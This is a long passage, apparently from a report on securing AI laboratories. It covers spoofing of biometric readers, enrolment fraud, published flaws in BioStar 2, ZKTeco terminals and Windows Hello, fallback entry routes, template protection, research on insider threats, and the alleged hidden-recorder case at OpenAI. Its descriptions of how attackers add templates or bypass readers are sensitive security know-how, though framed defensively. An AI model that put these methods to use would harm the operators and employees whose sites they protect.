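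That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3%, wrongly flagged 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine users, one percentage point more than the department allowed.

At the imaginary site with 8,000 entries a day, flagging 4.8% of genuine users would cause 384 false alarms daily, while a rate below 0.5% would cause fewer than 40. Because real attacks are rare, nearly every alarm at a well-run site will be false, and guards who deal with hundreds a day will soon stop taking them seriously. Twenty-three seconds is also a long time when people are queuing at the start of a shift.

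The rally's results were better for matching faces than for detecting spoofs. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the first phase tested 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all the minimum standards for matching a selfie to a document, and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A low false match rate therefore doesn't show how well a supplier's product detects a mask.

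These figures may overstate the risk at a door. The operator of a data centre chooses the camera and lighting, can add infrared or depth sensors, and can see who is standing there, whereas someone attacking a remote check can practise in private. NIST (2023) tested only passive software that detects false faces in ordinary two-dimensional images. None of these tests measures how much the extra sensors in a good door reader help, so an operator should ask for a test of the complete reader.

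### Attacks the detector has not seen

Most modern detectors learn from examples of genuine people and known artefacts, so they may miss a new kind of artefact. LivDet, a series of academic competitions, lets researchers measure how often this happens by keeping some kinds of artefact out of the training data.

*Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes the design of the 2021 fingerprint competition. For one of the two sensors, entrants could train on 1,250 images of live fingers and 1,500 of artefacts made from two materials. Each of two test sets had 2,050 live images and 2,460 of artefacts from three categories absent from the training data, so a detector that had only memorised the look of the first two materials would do badly.

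Iris researchers separate the two questions more clearly. *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses part of the data from the 2017 iris competition, in which the attacks are patterned contact lenses. It has 1,200 images for training, 1,800 for testing on known attacks and 1,800 for testing on unknown ones. The alarm threshold stays the same throughout, which is reasonably realistic because an operator can't adjust a reader to suit an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

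Researchers have published more than 200 papers proposing ways to detect false irises. *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2024) concludes that detectors keep improving on known attacks but still generalise poorly to unknown ones. Even a new brand or texture of contact lens can make them less reliable. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) also cites evidence that most existing methods fail on unfamiliar types of attack. The iris competition added AI-generated irises in 2023 and further unknown attacks in 2025.

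One response is to train the detector only on genuine irises, as *Diff-IrisPAD* does, so that it flags anything unusual without relying on a list of known attacks. The likely weakness is that some genuine users' eyes look unusual too. Someone with an eye injury or a cosmetic lens may set off the alarm every morning, and Europol points out that people wear such lenses for legitimate reasons.

A biometric reader's success against last year's artefacts is therefore weak evidence that it will detect next year's. It makes sense for operators to require software updates in the contract and to repeat the tests after each one. The most sensitive doors should also have other checks. A card and PIN force an attacker to steal or learn something as well as copy a biometric feature, and a person watching the door can notice things the designers did not anticipate.

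### AI-generated faces at a staffed door

AI can now produce a convincing moving image of a particular person's face, which has made deepfakes a serious problem for banks and others who check identity by video. They matter much less at a door with a guard beside it, because the attacker has to get the image to the camera, and a person holding a screen up to a reader is conspicuous however good the picture is. An ordinary photograph, which most employees have online, would work just as well unless the reader requires a movement, such as a turn of the head.

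Injection is also harder at a door. In a remote check, the attacker owns the phone and can interfere with its camera feed, but at a data centre the operator owns the camera and the cable. An intruder who can reach that cable is already a security problem that has little to do with AI.

Europol regards in-person checks in a fully controlled environment as the best way to prevent presentation attacks. This is expert judgement, and the study gives no figures for how often guards notice an artefact. Guards do make mistakes, and Europol cites a case from Hong Kong in which an air passenger travelled disguised as an old man. At a staffed door, a realistic mask is a greater worry than a deepfake because the attacker can wear it and keep both hands free.

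The protection also depends on the guard being close enough to see the whole person. Some operators have one guard in a control room who watches a dozen doors and opens them over an intercom. That guard sees only what the camera shows and has a few seconds to decide.

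## Enrolment, stored templates and overrides

A biometric lock compares the person at the door with a stored record, so anyone who can add, change or keep those records can decide whom it admits. A better sensor doesn't prevent this. If a dishonest administrator stores a stranger's fingerprint under an engineer's name, a more accurate sensor will recognise the stranger more reliably.

### Enrolling the wrong person

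Suppose the pump technician's cousin takes the technician's identity card to the badge office to enrol in her place, and the clerk barely glances at the photograph. The system will store the cousin's fingerprint under the technician's name and from then on treat the cousin as the technician. Someone with forged papers can enrol under an invented identity. A bribed clerk could also add an accomplice's fingerprint to an employee's record, because many systems store prints from several fingers per person in case of injury. Even an honest clerk may enrol someone under the wrong name by having the wrong record open.

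Face systems have a further weakness if people can enrol by sending in a photograph. Software can blend two faces into a "morph", a single picture that either person can match. Most research on morphs concerns passports. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that the best detection software is approaching a 2% error rate on low-quality morphs, both for morphs missed and for genuine photographs wrongly flagged. At a site that enrols 600 people a year, a 2% rate would mean wrongly questioning about 12 of them. A simpler defence is to take the picture on the spot, as German municipalities now do for passports at kiosks that also check for artefacts.

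The *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), sets out the basic precautions. Staff should verify the identity of everyone who receives a pass, and nobody may collect a pass for someone else. For contractors, the site should also confirm that the work is necessary and that the named company employs the person. The company must agree to report any change in that person's vetting or employment. A site could add a simple check of its own by having the newcomer's manager, who met the person at interview, attend the enrolment.

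The operator can also compare each newcomer's template with everyone else's, to catch a person who has enrolled under two names. At the imaginary 2,000-person site, about 18% of honest newcomers would match somebody by chance, as with strangers at a door that searches the whole list, and staff would have to investigate each match. A stricter threshold would leave fewer chance matches to investigate, but no threshold will catch someone who enrols only once, under a false name.

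### Administrators who can change the record

After enrolment, an administrator may be able to replace a template, attach it to another name or give its owner access to more doors. NPSA's guide says no "super-user" should have unrestricted access to the whole system. In its example, an enrolment officer adds and removes users, a guard handles alarms, a supervisor issues temporary passes, and an administrator maintains the database and software. A visiting engineer can log in only with a supervisor's or administrator's authentication, and can access the user database only while an administrator watches.

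Under this arrangement, the enrolment officer, on the lowest of the four staff levels, can still enrol someone, choose their access profile and produce their pass, so a single corrupt officer could give an outsider valid access. An administrator with control of the database could probably do the same without using the enrolment screen. To prevent this, an operator can keep every new or altered template inactive until a second person, preferably from another department, approves it. The log of changes should go to a computer where the administrators cannot edit it.

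Outsiders can gain an administrator's powers too. In August 2019 a research team found that a database belonging to BioStar 2, a web-based system for managing biometric locks, was exposed to the internet. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) describes 27.8 million records, including more than a million fingerprint records, logs of people's movements and unencrypted passwords. The researchers, who work for a website that reviews privacy software, concluded that an intruder could have added users or put a new fingerprint on an existing employee's account, then altered the logs. They did not report testing this on a real door.

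The manufacturer, Suprema, closed the exposure on 13 August, six days after the team first contacted it. Its president said nothing indicated that anyone had downloaded the data and that the incident affected a limited number of users of one cloud service, according to Biometric Update's *Suprema issues statement on biometric records exposure*. Noam Rotem, one of the researchers, replied that Suprema had never asked where the team connected from, so it could not know who had viewed the data. Nedap, a Dutch company whose door system can work with BioStar 2, said its product connected only to the version installed on customers' premises.

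Losing the passwords was probably the more urgent problem for door security. A thief with a fingerprint record still has to make a copy and get it past a sensor, whereas an administrator's password could be enough to enrol the thief's own finger. However, a company can change a password in minutes. A separate flaw in BioStar 2 prompted a US warning in September 2023, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] Suprema Inc. security advisory (AV23-581)* (2023) told users to install the necessary updates.

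The security company Kaspersky (2024) found 24 flaws in a face-recognition terminal made by ZKTeco. Some let an attacker remotely add unauthorised people to the terminal's user list, and others exposed employees' biometric data. Kaspersky said such readers are used in places ranging from offices to nuclear plants. It did not know at the time whether ZKTeco had issued fixes. MITRE's public entry for one of the most serious flaws, *CVE-2023-3939* (2024), records no reply from ZKTeco by 21 May 2024, five months after Kaspersky sent it the details. A US government assessment attached to the entry listed no known exploitation of that flaw. Owners of these terminals should ask the supplier which software version fixes each flaw.

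A third finding, from the German security company ERNW, concerns Windows Hello for Business, which lets employees log in to a computer with a face or fingerprint. ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) describes how someone with administrator rights on a computer could swap the identities attached to two users' face templates, so that each person's face opened the other's account. The templates were encrypted, but the computer held everything needed to decrypt them. TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello at Black Hat* reports a later demonstration in which one researcher enrolled on one laptop and planted the template on a colleague's laptop.

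ERNW did not expect Microsoft to change the standard design, partly because Microsoft already offers a stronger option. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, this option keeps face templates and matching in a protected part of the computer's memory, and matches fingerprints inside the sensor. It needs compatible hardware and does not support external cameras. Microsoft turns it on by default only on its newer "Copilot+" class of PC, so an AI laboratory has to check whether it is on in its other machines. Germany's federal information security office published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). The attack would not open a door, but any door system that keeps its encrypted templates and their key on one machine has the same weakness.

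Attackers may not need access to templates. Rapid7's *Keys to the Kingdom* describes a test in which the security company's staff, starting inside a client's computer network, reached a machine that ran the badge printer. They could watch the site's cameras, and they found a file of employees' door PINs and alarm codes, along with the combination of a safe that held keys. They then copied the badge of someone with access to the entire site, including its data centre. Rapid7, which sells such tests, does not report that anyone used the copy to get in, and the case involved no biometrics. If the site had also required a fingerprint check, the copied badge would not have been enough, provided the templates were not on the same poorly protected machine.

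Rapid7 blamed weak separation between the client's networks. NPSA recommends keeping door systems apart from other IT wherever possible. *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices* (Kaminsky, 2024) advises managing terminals only from a dedicated, isolated computer and sending their activity logs to the company's monitoring tools. These measures protect against intruders on the office network but do little against the legitimate administrator, who uses the dedicated computer, so the operator also needs the second approver.

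### Templates that stay on the readers

Many biometric readers, like door controllers, store their own copies of the data they need, including templates. When somebody leaves, the central system has to send each reader a command to delete its copy. Gaoping Xiao of AMAG Technology, an access-control company, warns in *De-provisioning emerges as the weakest link in access lifecycle management* that a person's biometric data may stay active in systems that are not properly synchronised with the personnel record.

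A biometric template that remains stored after a person's access is revoked won't open a door if the reader also checks a current list of permissions. It can still open the door if the reader has kept the old permission too, as an offline door controller may.

Small failure rates add up across a large building. Suppose a site has 40 readers, each holding every employee's template, and 600 employees leave each year. The site then has to delete 24,000 templates a year. If 99.9% of those deletions work, 24 templates will remain, each on a single reader where nobody is likely to look.

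An operator that erases the central record before the copies on the readers may lose the easiest way to find those copies, because the name no longer appears on any list that staff would check. It is safer to cancel the permission everywhere at once, wait for confirmation that each reader has deleted the template, and only then erase the central copy. The operator can keep an identification number with no biometric data attached and search the readers for it later.

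Restoring a backup can give people who have left access again. If a database fails and staff restore last month's copy, it will still contain the enrolments of everyone who has left since then, so the operator has to delete them again before reconnecting the doors. A reader sent away for repair or resale also still holds its templates unless someone wipes it first.

### PINs, keys and guards

Every biometric door needs a way to open without biometrics, because some people's fingerprints are too worn to enrol, sensors break, and a building must let people out in a fire. Cloud services also fail. Suprema's *BioStar 2 Cloud Service Incident Report* (2025) records an outage of eleven and a half hours.

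Whoever controls these alternatives can admit people without any biometric match, so the door is no more secure than the easiest of them.

| Way through | Why a site needs it | How it can admit the wrong person | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback PIN | The reader fails or cannot read someone | People share PINs or watch others type them | A personal PIN that works only with a card and for a limited time |
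| Mechanical key | Power or electronics fail | A copied key works until someone changes the lock, and leaves no entry in the log | Few keys, a sealed key safe with its own alarm, regular counts |
| Emergency release | People must be able to escape | Someone sets off an alarm or uses an exit to let others in | An alarm on each exit, a guard sent to it, a search before work resumes |
| Guard's override | A genuine employee is stuck outside | A guard gives way to a plausible story or a familiar face | A stored photograph on the guard's screen, a recorded reason, a supervisor's review |

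Fire safety puts the firmest limit on what an operator can do. NPSA states that a required escape route should not depend on the access-control system working. In a power cut, a "fail safe" door unlocks and a "fail secure" door stays locked. Designers can often provide both escape and security with a door that always opens by hand from the inside but stays locked from the outside, if local fire rules allow it. During an evacuation, guards focus on getting people out, so the search afterwards matters.

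Rules differ on how freely a site may substitute a PIN for a biometric check. Oracle's *Access Control* makes a badge with a biometric check the preferred entry control for the company's space in data centres, and permits an approved fallback only where that control is unavailable. The US defence checklist in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (IS)* (2026) accepts a card with either a biometric reader or a PIN for facilities that operate continuously. A site could therefore pass that item without biometrics, and two colleagues could then lend each other their cards and PINs. However, inspectors must record a failing if any entrance is deficient for even part of the day, so a side door that switches to PIN alone at night would presumably fail.

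Guards' overrides are the hardest of these to control, because guards are there partly to use their judgement. A supervisor can count overrides by door and by guard, and a sudden rise may mean that a sensor is failing or a guard has stopped checking.

### Protecting a fingerprint that nobody can reissue

A company can replace an employee's stolen password but not their fingerprint. A person has ten fingerprints, two irises and one face, and may use the same finger to open a door, unlock a phone and clock in at a later job.

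How much a thief gains depends on what the system stored. *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator* (Ingersoll, 2019) reports two positions on the BioStar 2 breach. Suprema said that nobody could reconstruct a complete fingerprint or face from its templates, while Belgium's data protection regulator said the breach had compromised fingerprints and identifying images of 2,000 staff at Adecco, an employment agency. Suprema's assurance covered complete reconstructions, but an artificial image only has to be close enough to the original to pass the matching threshold. Researchers at the University of Bologna had shown in 2007 that software could build such images from standard fingerprint templates.

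vpnMentor advised Suprema to store a hash of each fingerprint, meaning the output of a one-way calculation that nobody can run backwards. This works for passwords, but an ordinary hash changes completely if the input changes by one bit, and two readings of the same finger always differ. Template protection tries to get the benefits of a hash while allowing for those differences.

One method, which Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg published in 1999, hides a random secret behind the biometric reading. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ:

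**stored value = secret ⊕ first reading**

**stored value ⊕ new reading = secret ⊕ (differences between the two readings)**

The system chooses the secret from a set of widely spaced strings, so it can correct a few wrong bits. In a toy version with three bits, the possible secrets are 000 and 111. If the secret is 111 and the first reading is 101, the system stores 010. Later the same finger gives 100, which differs from the first reading by one bit. Combining 010 with 100 gives 110, which the system corrects to 111 because it is closer to that than to 000. A stranger whose reading is 010 would produce 000, and the system would refuse entry. Real systems use far longer strings and store a hash of the secret to check the recovered one.

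With cancelable templates, the software distorts the features using a changeable key, stores only the distorted version, and distorts every later reading the same way before comparing them. If someone steals the database, the operator discards the old templates, picks new keys and enrols everyone again, so the stolen copies no longer match anything. Two sites with different keys also cannot link their records of the same person.

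Both methods tend to lower accuracy, because the software has less information to compare, and both require the operator to guard the keys. Refitting an existing system can also be a large job. ERNW thought that tying the Windows encryption keys to users' biometric features would solve the problem it had found, but would require a massive overhaul of the design.

Neither method can be much stronger than the matching it relies on. An attacker who has stolen a protected template and any associated key can test other people's fingerprints against it without limit. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a collection of 10,000 unrelated prints would have about a 63% chance of containing one that works. Replacing a template also doesn't protect against a print lifted from a cup, because the real finger still matches the new template, and a good copy might too.

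Another option is to store the template only on the employee's own card, which leaves no central collection to steal. Either the reader or the card itself compares the finger with the template. The card must carry a digital signature from the operator, or an impostor could write their own template onto a blank card. Whoever holds the signing key therefore has an administrator's power over the doors. An employee who loses the card has to enrol again unless the operator keeps a central copy. The design also rules out doors that identify people without a card.

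### Shared badges against permanent risk

Sellers of biometric locks emphasise the risk of borrowed badges. Alcatraz's *Data center access control that starts at the door*, a marketing page for face readers, argues that a badge in the wrong hands defeats every computer defence behind the door. The alleged scan of Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China shows that the problem is real. Requiring a fingerprint or face makes casual lending much harder and makes the entry log better evidence of who was in the room. But an employee can still share access by passing on a fallback PIN, holding the door for a colleague or having a second person's finger enrolled on their record.

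Critics emphasise that stolen biometrics cannot be changed. After the BioStar 2 exposure, CPO Magazine's *Breach of Biometrics Database Exposes 28 Million Records* raised the prospect of victims becoming "a permanent security liability" wherever biometric systems are in use. Office of Sen. Warner (2019) quoted the US senator as saying, similarly, that people cannot replace facial data as they would a password. This is true, but a thief still has to get a copy past the biometric reader, and faces and fingerprints are hardly secret anyway. A stolen database mainly saves an attacker effort by linking thousands of people's features to their names, employers and access levels.

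The operator gets most of the benefit of biometric access control and can replace its readers after a breach, while the employee bears most of the lasting risk, which continues through every later job. The benefit seems large enough to justify a biometric check alongside a card for the hall that holds the model weights, preferably with the template stored on the card. A central store of everyone's fingerprints is much harder to justify for controlling the door of an ordinary office.

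### Deletion after the job ends

Illinois law requires a private company that holds biometric data to publish a retention schedule. The company must permanently destroy the data when the original purpose has ended or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. The purpose of a template that only opens doors would normally end with the job, so the employer would normally have to destroy it then, without waiting three years. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

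The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people. It sets no fixed deadline for deletion, but an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose for holding the data requires. A former employee can demand erasure "without undue delay", with exceptions such as data needed for a legal claim. An employer also needs a lawful ground for collecting the data, and European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer asks. France's data protection authority prefers templates to remain under the employee's control and expects employers to justify any other arrangement.

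These privacy laws mostly help security too. A deleted template cannot be stolen, and a company that must prove it has erased every copy has to know which readers hold one. But deleting a template is no substitute for revoking access, because a company might erase a leaver's fingerprint on the last day and leave the fallback PIN working. Waiting for a scheduled deletion before cancelling access would be worse, because even a month's delay, which a court might tolerate for deletion, is far too long to leave a leaver's access active.

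Deleting templates can conflict with security. A site that has dismissed someone for theft might want to keep that person's face template to recognise them if they apply again under another name or arrive with a contractor's crew. The GDPR would require a specific justification and a time limit for this, and the Illinois rule leaves little room for it once the original purpose has ended. The site can usually keep the person's name, the reason for the dismissal and the entry log, but these would not expose a good false identity, so it would have to rely on its document checks or on a colleague who remembers the face.

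## What research and recent cases show about insiders with access

Even a badge office and a biometric reader that never made mistakes would admit every employee entitled to enter. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how authorized employees misuse their access, mostly by collecting cases after the harm was done. These cases show fairly well how known offenders behaved, but they are much less useful for identifying the next one.

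### Sabotage in critical infrastructure

In May 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. The study, by Michelle Keeney, Eileen Kowalski and colleagues, examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which an insider used a computer to harm an employer or former employer.

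In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the production line onto a single server and bullied a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his co-workers, a program he had left behind deleted the software. The company put its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

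Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the saboteurs. Of these, 48% had been dismissed, 38% had resigned and 7% had been laid off. Employers had given 90% of the saboteurs administrator or other privileged access when they hired them, but only 43% of all saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Most used a compromised account, a shared one or one they had created in secret, and most connected remotely, so collecting their badges when they left would have done little to stop them. Two decades later, Muneeb Akhter allegedly followed the same pattern when he deleted databases after being dismissed.

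The warning signs were mostly ordinary. Before the attack, 80% of the saboteurs had worried others at work by, for example, arriving late, missing work, arguing with colleagues or doing their jobs badly. Supervisors or co-workers had nearly always noticed. In 92% of cases, a particular event, most often the loss of the job, prompted the attack, and 84% of the saboteurs were motivated at least partly by revenge. In about three cases in ten, someone else knew something about the insider's plans.

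These figures are a good reason to cancel all of a person's access at dismissal, including shared passwords. But even if the 49 cases were a random sample, which they were not, the true share of former staff could be anywhere from about 45% to 73%.

### Different crimes, different insiders

The same two organisations had published a study of banking and finance in 2004, and its insiders looked quite different.

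| | Sabotage study (2005) | Banking and finance study (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 49 | 23 |
| Leading motive | Revenge, at least in part (84%) | Money (81%) |
| Held a technical post | 86% | 23% |
| Still had authorised access | 43% | 78% |

Insiders who commit sabotage often do so because they have lost their jobs, but a bank clerk who steals needs to stay employed. An AI company that planned only for angry former administrators would therefore neglect theft.

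*The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), by Dawn Cappelli, Andrew Moore and Randall Trzeciak, draws on more than 700 cases, and the seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) draws on more than 3,000. The 2012 book treats sabotage, fraud and theft of intellectual property as separate problems with separate warning signs. Of the three, theft of intellectual property is closest to what worries an AI laboratory. The thieves were typically engineers, scientists, programmers or salespeople who took material they were allowed to use, often material they had helped create and felt they partly owned. Many took it within about a month of leaving their jobs.

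Employers can act on that last finding by reviewing what a departing employee downloaded in the final weeks. This would have worked badly against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, because he began copying files in May 2022, about nineteen months before he resigned.

Nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan studied organisations rather than offenders in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) and their edited book *Insider Threats* (2016), which draw on nuclear plants, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguards. These organisations had stricter vetting than any AI company and still failed to identify dangerous insiders. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had alarmed colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, yet his superiors wrote favourable evaluations and promoted him. Bruce Ivins kept his access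 to anthrax at an army laboratory while emailing a colleague about his paranoid thoughts. The FBI later concluded that he had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

Bunn and Sagan argue that managers have reasons not to act on what they see. A complaint creates work and may provoke a lawsuit, and a good specialist is hard to replace. They also warn against assuming that insiders act alone, since two of Indira Gandhi's guards killed her together in 1984. They reason from a few disasters, so they can't establish how often any of these mistakes leads to harm. But their argument does explain how 80% of saboteurs could worry their colleagues without anyone stopping them.

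Recent surveys of insider incidents count carelessness as well as deliberate abuse. The Ponemon Institute's *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report*, which the security company DTEX sponsored, put the average yearly cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million per organisation and the average time to contain one at 81 days. It attributed 55% of incidents to negligence, so a figure for "insider incidents" may consist largely of mistakes such as clicking on a malicious link. Ponemon surveyed organisations that had suffered incidents, so its results don't show how common incidents are.

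### What collections of cases cannot tell an employer

The case studies include only insiders who were caught. Sabotage tends to be noticed because a system stops working, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an employee of a Russian nuclear institute at Podolsk, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, taking amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. The institute did not notice, and the case might never have been recorded if police had not caught him by chance at a railway station with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries.

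Employers also settle many cases quietly, to protect their reputation or avoid a trial, so researchers who work from criminal files seldom see them. The published cases therefore lean towards crimes that were clumsy, destructive or expensive enough to prosecute, which is nearly the opposite of what a patient insider working for a foreign state would do.

The studies rarely have a comparison group. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of saboteurs had shown worrying behaviour, but they did not measure how many harmless employees in the same offices were also late, quarrelsome or bad at their jobs. Without that comparison, a manager can't tell whether such behaviour signals a risk of sabotage. Hindsight probably also inflates the 80% figure, because colleagues interviewed after an attack will remember arguments they would otherwise have forgotten.

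A short calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Let *p* be the share of staff who are planning serious harm, *s* the share of those people who show a warning sign, and *h* the share of harmless staff who show the same sign. Bayes' theorem gives:

**chance that a person with the sign is planning harm = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *h*(1 − *p*))**

In a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff, five people are planning harm. If the sign appears in 80% of the five, as in the sabotage study, and in 10% of everyone else, which is a guess, then four of the five will show it, along with about 500 harmless colleagues. About 0.8% of these 504 people are planning harm. That is eight times the rate among all staff, but more than 99% of the people who show the sign are innocent.

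| Harmless staff who show the sign | Harmless people flagged | Flagged people who are planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 7.4% |
| 10% | 500 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 1,499 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 3,996 | 0.1%, the same as for all staff |

Half of the flagged people would be guilty only if the sign appeared in about four of the 4,995 harmless employees, and hardly anything a manager can observe is that rare. Requiring two signs helps if they are independent of each other. If each appears in 10% of harmless employees, the chance that a flagged person is guilty rises from 0.8% to about 6%, though roughly two of the five guilty employees would be missed. In practice the signs tend to occur together, since someone going through a divorce, for example, may be late, short-tempered and in debt.

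Warning signs are still useful for deciding who should get a quick, harmless response. Talking with each of the 504 people for an hour would take one staff member about three months and might help many of them. Investigating each for 40 hours would occupy more than ten investigators for a year and leave 500 innocent people feeling accused, which can itself make people disgruntled. Direct evidence of misconduct, such as a bulk download from a server the person has no reason to use, justifies a stronger response because harmless employees rarely do such things.

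### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

The clearest recent allegation of physical spying by an insider at an AI company concerns an office rather than a data centre. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the government's account. The man arrested, Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper behind the television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. It was plugged into one of the television's USB ports, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September.

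Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or join the meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

OpenAI had cameras elsewhere in the building but none in the conference room when the recorder was placed there, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Existing footage showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, which is weak evidence on its own because employees routinely walk past meeting rooms. After finding the recorder, the company added a camera inside the room. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October it filmed him entering and looking behind the television. He allegedly left a bag in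 another room the same day, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

The complaint also cites computer records allegedly showing that, before the recorder appeared, Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Many employees make such searches to book a room, so the searches would have given almost no warning at the time and became informative only after the recorder appeared.

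OpenAI dismissed Alfozan. In a statement carried by ABC News, a spokesperson said the company had used its own models to identify the device and its origin, and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement came only days after the arrest, while the investigation was still open. It also does not mention conversations, which are the information most obviously at risk in a meeting room.

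On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bail in full, which the judge compared to "a blank check". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, has been released on $1 million bail with an electronic ankle monitor, and is due to stand trial in January 2027.

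On 24 November the same judge allowed his release with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

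Prosecutors asked the next day for the bond to be revoked, and a hearing was set for 3 December. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports new claims from that motion. Investigators say they have found dozens of meeting recordings, including at least one of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. They say many of the discussions may contain trade secrets. Focal News' summary should be read with some caution, because it says the device was planted on 5 October, after the recorder had already been found on 30 September.

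All of these claims are still allegations. A conviction on the present charge would not establish whether he was working for anyone, because the charge concerns the interception, not its purpose.

If the account is correct, the case has practical lessons about access and detection. Alfozan was allowed in the building but apparently barred by a rule from the conference room. Either the lock's access list wrongly included him, no lock enforced the list, or somebody let him in. The recorder was found two days after it was installed, but if dozens of earlier recordings really exist, that is only how long that one device went undetected, and the recording had gone on for longer.

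Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That is reasonable, but tighter computer permissions would not have stopped a recorder. Locked meeting rooms and regular sweeps for hidden devices might have, and SL3, the middle of the five security levels, already includes such sweeps.

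### Why conversation is harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why research secrets, which they call algorithmic insights, are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a small number of servers, limit how fast data leaves them and log every access. None of these measures works well for algorithmic insights, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives, and a competent person can use them almost anywhere.

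Spoken secrets also take up almost no space when transcribed. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's meeting comes to about 9,000 words, or some 54 kilobytes of text. A one-terabyte set of weights is more than 18 million times as large. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the weights for months would let the transcript through almost instantly, and a recorder in someone's pocket bypasses the network.

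Conversations leave no record of who learned what. An investigator may be able to find the log entry for a copied file, but not a trace of a researcher describing a training method to a friend over dinner, and the researcher may not realise that it mattered. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence, along with weaknesses in staffing and procedure, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. They identified careless talk at conferences and social events as a major risk. Insider studies that count prosecutions will miss almost all of these disclosures.

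The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. If 300 researchers all know the same ten valuable techniques, any one of them can leak all ten. If the company splits them into ten groups of 30, each with one technique, a single researcher can leak only that technique, and there are 30 suspects instead of 300. But somebody has to combine the techniques into a working model, and those people still know all ten. The other researchers lose the chance to notice that another group's method would solve their own problem.

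Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights. Their two highest security levels include limits on researchers' travel and communication and rooms shielded against stray signals, and some of these measures may need government help. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. Protecting insights while neglecting weights makes less sense, because anyone who obtains a model can work out some of the techniques behind it.

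### What AI companies do about their own staff

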